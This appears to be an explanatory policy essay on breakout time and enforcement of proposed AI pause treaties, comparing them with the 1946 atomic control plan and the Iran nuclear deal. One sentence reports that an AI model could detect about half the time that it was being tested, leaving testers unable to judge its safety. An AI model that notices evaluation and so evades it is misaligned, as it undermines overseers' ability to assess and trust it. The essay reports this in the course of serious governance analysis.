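# Breakout Time and the Enforcement of AI Treaties

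## What breakout time is and how it bears on enforcement

Breakout time is how long a violator needs, from the start of a violation, to obtain the dangerous thing an agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the dangerous thing is enough uranium or plutonium for one bomb. Since 2025, writers on AI policy have applied the idea, sometimes under other names, to proposed agreements that would limit or pause the most advanced AI. In that setting, breakout time ends when the violator has a dangerous model. These agreements are still only proposals. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI by regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

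What the other parties can do about cheating depends on how much time the cheater needs. If cheating takes years, they have time to inspect, argue over the evidence and impose penalties. But they may not learn of a violation that takes only weeks until it is over, so any measures to stop it have to be in place before it starts.

### What an AI agreement would limit

Developers make an AI model by training it. During training, chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time until its answers improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further without repeating the original training. Compute means the chips and the computing work used to train and run models.

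A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about nine and a half months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 would take about one month.

Most proposals focus on compute because developers need it and cannot easily hide large amounts of it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives both reasons and reports that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Proposals usually set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes as a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Treaty drafters can state the threshold in total FLOP or in FLOP per second, and inspectors then have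 to monitor any set of chips that could exceed it.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, can shorten the time to the next model while a treaty's thresholds stay the same.

### The timing condition

Stopping a cheat takes time at three points. The detection delay runs from the start of the violation until the other parties know of it. The decision delay runs from then until someone with authority orders a response. The response time runs from the order until the response stops the violation or offsets it. Enforcement after the fact works only if all of this fits inside the breakout time:

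*detection delay + decision delay + response time < breakout time*

Arms controllers have long reasoned this way. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (the IAEA, which inspects civil nuclear sites), wrote in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that breakout time must be long enough for both detection and the action needed to bring Iran back into compliance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an AI pause between two powers, has a similar condition. The combined delay in detecting and responding to a secret project must be shorter than the time the project needs to catch up with a paused leader.

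The decision delay is the easiest to leave out because it is political and no instrument measures it. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group working on nuclear reductions, asks "who decides whether an activity is illegal?" directly after asking whether anyone can detect it. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that in 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. A government that wants less doubt before it acts will usually wait longer, which leaves less of the breakout time for its response.

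Even a formal standard of timely detection can leave too little time to respond. The IAEA bases its requirements on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. It allows 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, 1 to 3 months for the same materials in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. As an example of the time available for detection, it gives the whole span from diversion to the end of the path. On that reading, an inspector could find the diversion on the last day and still be in time, leaving no days for a response. The figures do leave some slack, because they exclude transport and final assembly and assume that the violator has already built and tested everything else it needs. But the timing condition requires enough time after detection for others to decide and act.

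Published breakout times also have different starting points. Henderson (2021), in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, says the meaning of "breakout" is "often unclear or inconsistent", and separates a legal sense (a state leaves its treaty commitments) from a technical one (a state gets the capability before anybody can stop it). Some writers count from the decision to cheat, some from the first forbidden act, and some from the day the other parties find out. If a project involves four months of planning and then twelve months of forbidden work, and the other parties discover it three months into that work, its breakout time is sixteen, twelve or nine months, depending on the starting point. Here, breakout time is counted from the first forbidden act, so it is twelve months in this example, with nine months left after detection.

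The end point of breakout time needs to be defined with the same care. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that the usual nuclear figure covers only the time needed to produce enough uranium gas for one bomb. Turning the gas into a working weapon would take several months or longer, and few states would run the risk for a single untested device. The figure is therefore cautious because of how it is defined.

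### An invented example

The same response can succeed under a hypothetical agreement with a breakout time of 12 months and fail under one with a breakout time of 2 months.

| Breakout time | Detection delay | Decision delay | Response | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 2 months | Sanctions that bite after 12 months | 17 months | Fails, 5 months late |
| 12 months | 3 months | 2 months | Shutdown in 1 month | 6 months | Works, 6 months to spare |
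| 2 months | 1 month | 1 month | Shutdown in 1 month | 3 months | Fails, 1 month late |
| 2 months | 1 month | 1 month | Any response, however fast | At least 2 months | Fails |

The response window is the time inspectors have to find a violation. It equals the breakout time minus the time needed to decide and act. With twelve months of breakout time and a one-month shutdown, the window is nine months. With sanctions it is minus two months, so they would take effect two months too late even if inspectors found the violation the day it began. If the decision takes a month, the agreement with a two-month breakout time leaves no window for a one-month shutdown, however good the inspectors are.

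Sanctions that come too late to stop a violation might still deter it, because a government that expects to suffer for years afterwards may not cheat. But this assumes that sanctions could still hurt the violator, and the fear about a dangerous model, as about a country's first nuclear bomb, is that it might make its owner too powerful to punish.

### Open breakout and covert projects

A violator can break out openly at its declared sites, perhaps after expelling the inspectors, and rely on speed. It can also work secretly at undeclared sites and rely on not being detected, which writers on nuclear weapons call "sneak-out".

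Whether a state hides its breach changes the detection delay more than anything else. Writing for the Washington Institute before the Iran deal, Heinonen estimated that the IAEA would notice an unconcealed breach within about two weeks at worst, and that its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran hid the breach, environmental samples would take at least two months to analyse and a confirming set at least another month. He gave no figure for a wholly separate secret plant, but listed programmes that outsiders had found late, including the Russian centrifuge programme, which went undetected for years.

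A quoted breakout time usually describes declared sites, but American intelligence agencies thought Iran more likely to use secret ones, according to the Arms Control Association. A violator can also combine the two, for instance by enriching uranium part of the way at a known plant and finishing at a small hidden one. The AI equivalent would be a developer that trains a model up to the permitted limit in a monitored data centre, copies out the weights and continues training it elsewhere.

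Sources disagree about how easily an AI project could be hidden. The AI company Anthropic said in June 2026 that training is far easier to hide than a missile silo, according to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), while the United Nations lists detectability among the advantages of controlling compute. Much of the disagreement is about size. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year pause on training. Some of them argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that going significantly beyond the scale of today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, though they concede that a single computer training a small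 model may be impossible to detect. A covert project at the largest scale therefore seems unlikely to succeed for now, but its chances would improve as dangerous models come to require less compute.

Chips already sold are the weak point because their owners are easier to identify than their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified the facilities for only about 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a determined inspectorate would locate more.

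### The scale of enforcement powers

The parties can respond to a violation with measures that range from mild to severe, but the severe ones are not always fast. Publicity is the easiest to use. An inspectorate can announce a violation within days, but the training run will continue unless the violator fears for its reputation or fears further action. Sanctions, such as trade and banking restrictions, penalize the violator for continuing. Their damage takes months to build up, and even then the violator's leaders must decide to stop.

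Cutting off the supply of chips is unusually practical for AI because the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. A few governments acting together could cut off that supply quickly. But the violator would keep the chips it already had, so the cutoff would limit the project's growth but not affect a training run already in progress.

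Forced shutdown stops the run itself. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort that stays reliable when subtler monitoring leaves doubt, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. That works if every chip sits in a controlled facility, but a covert site has no such shutoff point. Long before a shutdown is ordered, somebody has to gather the chips in known places and give someone other than the violator access to the shutoff.

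Custody means that the parties place chips, plants or models under outside or shared control before any violation, so that a would-be violator must first seize them back. This burdens honest parties more than any penalty does, since they give up control without having done anything wrong.

Pre-emptive force is at the top of the scale, meaning sabotage or attack to stop a project before it produces something dangerous. The legal tradition allows force in self-defence against an "imminent threat", a test that dates from a nineteenth-century case and relied on visible military preparation. Air University's *Re-evaluating Decision Timelines and the 'Imminent Threat' Standard* argues that shrinking nuclear breakout times have made that test increasingly inadequate. A government that waits until a threat is plainly imminent may act too late, but acting earlier risks attacking a project that was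 never a violation, because a data centre doing forbidden work can look much like one doing permitted work.

The wronged party can also resume its own development, which does not fit on this scale. This is the response in Gan's model, and it offsets the violation without stopping it. That may be enough if the worry is falling behind a rival. If the worry is that the AI model itself is dangerous to everyone, resuming development makes things worse. In Gan's example, catastrophe is more likely when both sides advance than when only one does.

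### Repairing a failed condition

When the delays add up to more than the breakout time, a treaty's designers can speed up detection and decision-making, lengthen the breakout time, or act before there is a violation.

In principle, the least intrusive fix is to detect and respond to breaches faster. Inspectors could work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests. Chips could report on their own use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements resting on verification alone become unstable if states believe a fast enough dash could be decisive, but adds that with near-real-time checks the dash would have to succeed in perhaps a matter of hours. The parties could also agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what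 follows from it, as in the hypothetical agreement described in War on the Rocks. In the two-month example, a week to detect, a week to decide and a month to shut down would leave about two weeks to spare. The drawback is that the parties would act on more false alarms, because a standing order to shut down leaves little time to check whether the breach was a bookkeeping error. None of these measures would speed up the discovery of undeclared sites.

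Treaty designers can lengthen breakout time by limiting what a violator starts with. The Iran deal capped centrifuges and uranium to extend it to one year. The October 2026 proposal for a ten-year pause would replace today's chips with ones that run approved models but are of no practical use for training new models.

Custody works the same way. Suppose the parties in the two-month example store most of their chips under joint guard, and a violator would need three more months to seize or replace them. Breakout time is now five months, so the one-month shutdown, which failed before because enforcement took three months in total, succeeds. A seizure would also be hard to miss, which would probably shorten the detection delay.

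Breakout time is therefore partly a choice by the treaty's designers, so the technology alone doesn't determine the right enforcement. A short breakout time calls for custody or force, but enough custody lengthens it, and ordinary inspection may then be enough for the rest. How much control designers have over breakout time, and what they must give up to lengthen it, depends on the technology and on what the parties will accept.

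The condition does not apply to pre-emptive force used before a violation, because there is no violation to detect and no proof to wait for. The state using force must instead rely on a guess about another government's intentions, and that guess could be wrong in many ways.

### Why AI is harder to time than uranium

For uranium, the calculation is fairly simple. One bomb takes about 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and enriching that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units of separation work. According to Washington Institute figures, 9,000 of Iran's basic centrifuges, each doing about one unit a year, would need six to seven months. Starting with uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent would cut that to three months. People argued over the inputs, but they knew the endpoint was enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

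Nobody knows at what point an AI model becomes dangerous. No agreed amount of compute marks that point, and testing a finished model may not settle the question either. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told the company they could not say whether it was safe. Compute is also an unreliable measure of how close a developer is to a dangerous model. As training methods improve, a run that stays under a treaty's compute threshold can produce a model that the threshold was meant to prevent.

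The pace can also change during a breakout, because a better AI model can help build the next one, whereas enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster. According to Geo News, Anthropic says its internal data already show AI dramatically speeding up AI development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less certainty about how far that will accelerate capabilities. This caution seems right, but a treaty's designers still have to estimate the acceleration numerically. If the twelve months in the invented example turned out to be five, the shutdown that worked with half a year to spare would come a month too late.

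## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic plants

The argument that short warning calls for custody dates from the first months after the Second World War. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on the control of atomic energy, and the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, needed a proposal for it. A committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, gave the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. The consultants included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. After seven weeks, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) recommended that an international body own and run every plant that could make bomb material. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

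The consultants listed six requirements for a workable plan. One was the timing condition, that danger signals must come early enough for other nations, acting alone or together, to take appropriate action.

### Why inspection would not be enough

In 1946 the consultants unanimously concluded that a treaty to outlaw the bomb offered no prospect of security if each nation ran its own atomic plants and inspectors checked that the work was peaceful. They had started with this plan, as had most people who thought about the problem that year. Its weakness was that much of the work that leads to atomic power also leads to a bomb, so an inspector in a lawful plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the output.

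Inspection would also have been a heavy practical burden. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. They would also need to know where scientists, and probably students, worked. Few good engineers would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the science, and they could not look for a type of factory they had never heard of. Every inspection would cast doubt on the host nation's honesty in front of its own citizens, and the consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

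The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave the most weight to rivalry between nations. If countries may lawfully run plants that could soon be used to make bombs, each has to fear that another will do so, and that fear is a reason to start a secret programme. The report's case against inspection was therefore mainly political, but the same problem also slows enforcement. Evidence about a government's purpose is slow to gather and easy to dispute, which lengthens both the detection delay and the decision delay. Not all later negotiators accepted the report's conclusion. The Iran deal, for example, left the plants in national hands and relied on inspection with a one-year margin.

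### Dangerous and safe activities

International ownership changes what inspectors have to look for. If only the consultants' proposed international body, the Atomic Development Authority, may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner says the ore is for. Because nobody has to prove intent, governments have less to argue about before they act.

The consultants wanted the Authority to own only the dangerous activities. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved, or with slight changes could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and turning that into a weapon. The Authority would therefore take over uranium mining and refining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence.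 They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually run power reactors on fuel that the Authority had treated to make it hard to use in bombs.

The power reactors were the borderline case, and the consultants judged them partly by how long a violator would need to make bombs. The violator would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, undo the treatment and build weapons plants. Barnard and colleagues thought this might take two or three years and yield only a small number of bombs. They called such reactors safe as long as they had at least minimal supervision.

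Under this division, the Authority would still produce about half of all atomic power, because the safe reactors would run on fuel that only the dangerous plants could make, and making it would release about as much power as the safe reactors produced. The dividing line could also move as the science advanced, so the Authority was to do its own research, even on bombs. Drawing a line was possible because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and rich uranium ore occurs only under special geological conditions.

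### Seizure as a danger signal

Each of the Authority's plants would have to be in some country, and that country's army could seize it. The consultants did not think guards could prevent this, and expected any United Nations force to be little more than a token. They relied instead on the Authority's charter to spread plants and stockpiles across countries, so that if one host seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. AI 2040 Plan A, a proposal discussed later, uses a related idea by placing data centres within a rival's reach.

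Nobody could miss the seizure of a plant, and the consultants wanted signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid" because the public would have to react to them. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, reproduced by Famous Trials, estimates that it would take "a year or more" after a seizure to produce enough bombs to have an important influence on a war.

That figure depended on how the Authority built and stocked its plants. It would choose the least dangerous designs possible and keep stockpiles small and, as far as practicable, in a form unsuitable for bombs. A violator who seized the plants would then get no large store of bomb material, and would still have to make both the material and the weapons. The consultants were well informed, but they showed no calculation for the year, and they wrote in their introduction that security rules kept some of the facts they relied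 on out of print. Outsiders therefore had no way to check their judgment.

With an open seizure, the detection delay is close to zero, so nearly the whole year is left for deciding and responding. The consultants' chapter on the transition, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, says the warning would give the United States time to take over the available plants and prepare for atomic war. This response would not necessarily stop the violator, but it would offset the violation, as resuming development does under an AI pause. If every country needs a year from the day it takes over its plants, one with a two-month decision delay will have its bombs two months after the violator. A country with no plants on its soil could not respond in this way.

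### Denaturing

Denaturing was a treatment meant to make reactor fuel hard to use in bombs. It means mixing the explosive material with another isotope, a variant of the same element with a different atomic weight. The mixture still works in a reactor but makes a poor bomb or none. Ordinary chemical methods cannot separate the two isotopes because their chemistry is the same, so a violator would need a separation plant like the huge wartime ones at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, though smaller. Denaturing was therefore meant to lengthen breakout time by adding a slow step between the fuel and the bomb.

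Newspaper readers took denaturing for more than that, and the government soon corrected them. The State Department published the consultants' report on March 28, and on April 9 it released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including two of the five consultants, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas. In the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the scientists put the delay at one to three years if the violator first had to build separation plants and then process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If the plants already existed, the delay would be "some months". The scientists thought it unwise to count on even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They added that denaturing would sometimes only weaken a bomb, and that no system of control could rest on it alone.

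The scientists still expected denaturing to help, but its value depended on detecting secret work, which was the problem it was supposed to ease. A hidden separation plant would cut the delay from years to months, and other governments might not learn of the plant until the violator used it. Any breakout time that includes a slow technical step has this weakness, because a violator can complete the step secretly in advance.

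### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations commission. In his speech of June 14, 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority and its control of dangerous work, but added penalties. The treaty would fix these in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing a plant or running a dangerous project without a licence. The United Nations Charter let each of the five great powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) veto penalties in the Security Council. Baruch wanted no veto to protect violators of this treaty.

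His reason was lack of time. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the delegates. He said that another country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, perhaps much less if it had prepared secretly. He was estimating the time needed to make a single bomb, whereas the consultants' estimate of a year or more was for making enough bombs to matter in a war. Baruch doubted that any nation would start a war with only one.

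By his figures, spreading the plants around the world also has a drawback. A host country that might otherwise have needed several years to build a bomb would need about one, because it would have a factory within reach. But the other countries would see the violation on the day it happened and would have similar plants of their own.

Secret preparation weakens that exchange. Suppose a violator spends ten months secretly building a weapons workshop, then seizes a plant and has a bomb four months later. Breakout time is fourteen months, but the other parties discover the violation at the seizure and have only four months to respond. According to an American policy statement held by DTIC, the US military's technical library, control could give about one year's warning at most of a full-scale atomic attack, and countries must be ready to use sanctions that include war.

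Abolishing the veto would have removed one cause of long delays in reaching a decision. But it would not have made a great power easier to punish, since punishing the Soviet Union or the United States could easily have led to war. Delegates who applauded the speech privately criticized the veto clause as "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, rejected the American plan on July 24. The proposed body would decide by majority vote and would not answer to the Security Council. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) notes that the United States clearly had the majority. To the Soviet government, giving up the veto meant letting a rival's allies decide when the Soviet Union had cheated and how to respond.

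Gromyko had already made a counter-proposal on June 19. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) proposed a plain ban. Governments would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six, according to a newspaper report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). Only the United States had any bombs. At the end of July, Gromyko said that the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would have kept its veto, could also impose sanctions. He called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated and said that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control (Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*). Without strong inspection, the other parties would have depended largely on their own spies to learn of a violation, and nobody could have said how long that would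 take.

### Who gives up what first

Once the Authority was running plants in many countries, its security would depend fairly little on anyone's good faith, but the transition to that point was difficult. The consultants wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, so foreign geologists would survey Soviet territory and the Authority would take control of any uranium they found, while American plants stayed in America. Acheson's committee noted in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. The consultants reassured American readers that, if the plan broke down during the transition, their country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Soviet readers therefore had good reason to refuse, because a breakdown would leave their country with its uranium mapped and no bomb.

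To negotiate at all, the Americans would also have to share secret knowledge that they could not take back. Acheson's committee thought that the first disclosures might shorten a rival's five-year programme by as much as a year. Barnard and colleagues conceded that it would be unwise to start without some valid hope that the parties would act in good faith. Custody raises this difficulty in general, because a state has to hand over its plants before it has seen whether its rivals will comply.

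The talks stalled over the order of these steps. The United States wanted a working control system before it reduced its stockpile, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. Neither side moved in the six months after Baruch's speech. The Soviet Union abstained in the commission's vote at the end of December, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. A better sequence of steps might not have saved it. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a history written for Congress, describes a Soviet Union that was working hard to build its own bomb while Europe split into two camps.

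The commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, two months after the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. In March 1946, Acheson's committee had seriously doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could arm itself with atomic weapons within five years. The Soviet test came less than three and a half years later, though a single test did not amount to an arsenal.

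## The Iran nuclear deal and its one-year margin

After the 1946 plan failed, countries continued to own their nuclear plants, and inspectors checked how they used them. The consultants behind that plan had warned that a lawful plant could leave its owner close to having a bomb, and by 2013 this was true of Iran. It had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and held nearly 7,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas. These figures come from *Sanctions and the JCPOA* (Nephew, 2015), the Senate testimony of a former American official who took part in the talks with Iran.

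In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

The deal was designed mainly to lengthen Iran's breakout time. American negotiators had instructions to raise it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Secretary of State John Kerry put breakout time before the deal at about two months (FPRI, *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock*, 2015), and White House adviser Colin Kahl put it at two to three months (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *No Better Deal to Find, White House Advisor Claims*). A 2026 proposal for an AI pause, described in the next section, takes the deal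 as its model.

### How the calculation works

The IAEA's standard amount for one bomb contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion, according to *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center. With the work of enrichment counted in separative work units, breakout time is a simple division:

*breakout time in years = work needed for one bomb ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year)*

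For ten years the deal let Iran enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, the IR-1. Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculates from IAEA production data that an IR-1 did about 0.79 units of enrichment work a year, so 5,060 of them would do about 4,000. It also estimates that enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 4,000 units, so the permitted centrifuges would have needed about twelve months.

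The twelve-month estimate is less exact than it looks. The Wisconsin Project assumes a bomb with only 16 kilograms of uranium in its finished core. Heinonen used the IAEA's larger quantity, with 5,000 units per bomb and one unit a year per machine. Both figures are about a quarter higher than the Wisconsin Project's, so they also give twelve months for 5,060 machines. Combining the smaller bomb with the faster machine gives nine and a half months, while the larger bomb and slower machine give fifteen.

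The one-year margin depended on limiting Iran's stored uranium as well as its centrifuges. About one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235. At 4 percent enrichment the share is one in 25, so the centrifuges have already removed more than four fifths of the unwanted atoms. Nephew estimates that this first stage takes 60 to 70 percent of the enrichment work for a bomb. A violator with a large stock of low-enriched uranium could skip it. By the Wisconsin Project's figures, 1,053 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas would be enough for one bomb and would need only 955 more units of enrichment work, which 5,060 centrifuges could do in about three months. Iran had 8,306 kilograms in late 2015. The deal limited it to 300 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, for fifteen years.

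The table shows how much the estimated breakout time depends on the inputs. All rows assume 5,060 centrifuges. The 300-kilogram rows assume that Iran uses up the permitted stock and then continues with natural uranium.

| Work for one bomb from natural uranium | Work per machine per year | Starting material | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 units | 0.79 units | Natural uranium | 12 months |
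| 5,000 units | 1 unit | Natural uranium | 12 months |
| 4,000 units | 1 unit | Natural uranium | 9.5 months |
| 5,000 units | 0.79 units | Natural uranium | 15 months |
| 4,000 units | 0.79 units | 300 kg low-enriched, then natural | About 9.5 months |
| 5,000 units | 0.79 units | 300 kg low-enriched, then natural | About 12.5 months |
| 4,000 units | 0.79 units | Ample low-enriched uranium | 3 months |

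The official estimate of about a year rested on the IAEA's quantity and the observed output of the IR-1, assumptions close to those in the row that gives 12.5 months. Some outside experts thought Iran could save several months by improving the machines or connecting them more efficiently. But *Uranium* points out that Iran had never made weapons-grade uranium and could not count on everything working the first time.

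### What fits inside a year

The deal's strong point was fast detection at declared plants. Sensors measured enrichment levels continuously and inspectors could visit the most sensitive sites every day, so Nephew expected inspectors to detect a dash for a bomb almost immediately.

The deal set a 24-day limit for resolving the IAEA's requests about suspected undeclared sites. Iran had 14 days from a request to satisfy the agency. If it did not, a Joint Commission of the eight parties had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the four Western governments and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Gromyko had refused a similar arrangement in 1946. Critics objected that 24 days would let Iran clean up a site. This is a real concern for a small workshop that never held nuclear material, but less so for an enrichment plant,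 because uranium leaves traces that are hard to remove.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) sets out a separate timetable for penalties. The Joint Commission had 15 days to settle a complaint. Foreign ministers then had 15 more, while an advisory panel could give an opinion, and the commission had a final 5 days to consider that opinion. A party that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return 30 days later. These steps add up to 65 days. Nephew allows for as many as 80, which is the total if the panel starts only after the ministers have finished.

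The last step, known as snapback, dealt with the veto problem that Baruch had raised in 1946. The Security Council would vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions, and if it did not pass within 30 days, the sanctions would return. Any permanent member could veto the resolution, so one of them could restore the sanctions even if Russia and China objected. But Iran had announced that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal, so a government using snapback had to be ready to lose the limits and perhaps the inspections too.

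If Iran had openly begun to enrich uranium for a bomb, detection would have taken two weeks in Heinonen's worst case, and the dispute process another 65 days. UN sanctions would therefore have returned after about eleven weeks, more than nine months before Iran could have had enough material for a bomb. Under the breakout time of two to three months that preceded the deal, sanctions would have returned at about the time Iran had the material.

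If Iran had hidden the breach, inspectors might have needed 24 days to get access to the site and three months for two rounds of environmental samples. The dispute steps would have brought the total time before sanctions returned to about six months. Heinonen and Henderson, quoted by the Washington Institute, thought that proving almost any violation would take several months, even without hidden facilities.

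The deal therefore left time to impose sanctions, but it is doubtful that they could have stopped a dash for a bomb. Iran's economy shrank by 6.6 percent in 2012 and 2013, when sanctions were harshest, yet Nephew concedes that Iran kept expanding its nuclear programme. A government that had decided to race for a bomb would probably tolerate even greater economic losses for a few months. A military strike would fit easily within a year, and Nephew said he would favour force over sanctions if inspectors exposed a covert programme close to success. He argued that a one-year margin would let a president try diplomacy and pressure first, learn more about Iran's intentions, and still have time to strike.

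Jeffrey (2015), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Offers Shaky Compromise*, accepts that the deal gave other countries time to respond with sanctions or a strike, but calls it a bad agreement because it bought time while leaving Iran able to make bomb material. Earlier deals had taken that ability away from Libya. Iran took about two thirds of its centrifuges out of service, for example, but the deal let it store them under IAEA monitoring at Natanz, next to the plant they came from. A Belfer Center policy brief finds it plausible that Iran could reinstall them all within 45 days, as its nuclear chief had warned. With 15,000 running, Iran would then need three months or less to make enough material for a bomb, for a total of about four and a half months. Sanctions would take eleven weeks to return, which would leave them less than two months to work.

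Inspectors would have seen the machines leaving storage, so this weakness affected the length of the margin, not detection. Shipping the machines abroad, as in the custody approach of 1946, would have removed it. The deal did something similar with uranium by having Iran send most of its surplus out of the country. Nephew responded to demands for stricter terms by saying that Iran would never have agreed to go decades without a serious nuclear programme.

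### Objections to the measure

Several specialists doubted that breakout time was the right measure, partly because it leaves out the work of turning the material into a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) reports that former American officials thought this work might take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to make the material and about two years to build a bomb. The article warns that treating the shorter figure as the deadline makes a military strike look more urgent than it is.

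Nevertheless, there is a good reason to measure breakout time only until a country has enough uranium for a bomb. Enrichment needs large halls of machines that inspectors can watch, while a small team could shape the metal and test the explosives in an ordinary workshop. Once a country has the uranium, outsiders can no longer be confident of finding it. If enforcers waited for the later steps, they would have more time but know less about where to act.

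The measure also leaves out secret sites. Defense One notes that a country using only secret sites would take much longer, because it would have to build and supply them first. But more of that time would pass before anyone knew. To address this, the deal provided for monitoring of the supply chain. The IAEA could watch the production of uranium for 25 years and of centrifuges for 20, and Iran had to buy nuclear equipment through a channel in which the United States had a vote. To run a secret plant, Iran would also have needed a secret source of uranium and a secret centrifuge factory. Monitoring the supply chain was probably the deal's best protection, though it could not account for anything Iran had hidden beforehand. Heinonen wanted the IAEA to establish how many centrifuges Iran had and where they all were, and noted that Iran had not yet let the agency check that its declarations were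 complete.

The one-year margin was also expected to shrink over time, because it depended on limiting Iran to a centrifuge based on 1970s technology. Iran's more advanced IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges do an estimated 3 to 5 units a year, according to Henderson, so about 1,000 of the best could replace the 5,060 that the deal allowed. Iran could begin installing these machines from the deal's eleventh year. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) studied Iran's unpublished enrichment plan after the Associated Press obtained it, and estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13. Estimates in *Uranium* for year 15 ranged from a few weeks to two or three months.

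The ten years began in January 2016, so the full margin would have started to shrink in January 2026 even if everyone had kept to the deal. Nephew replied that a president would still be free to declare the programme a threat, abandon the deal or use force. That is true, but once the margin had shrunk, the president would again have had only a few months to act.

### From a year to weeks

The deal broke down before its expiry could matter. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying. In January 2019 the director of national intelligence still put breakout time at about a year. Iran waited until May 2019 to announce that it would stop observing some limits, and by July it had exceeded the caps on its stockpile and its enrichment level.

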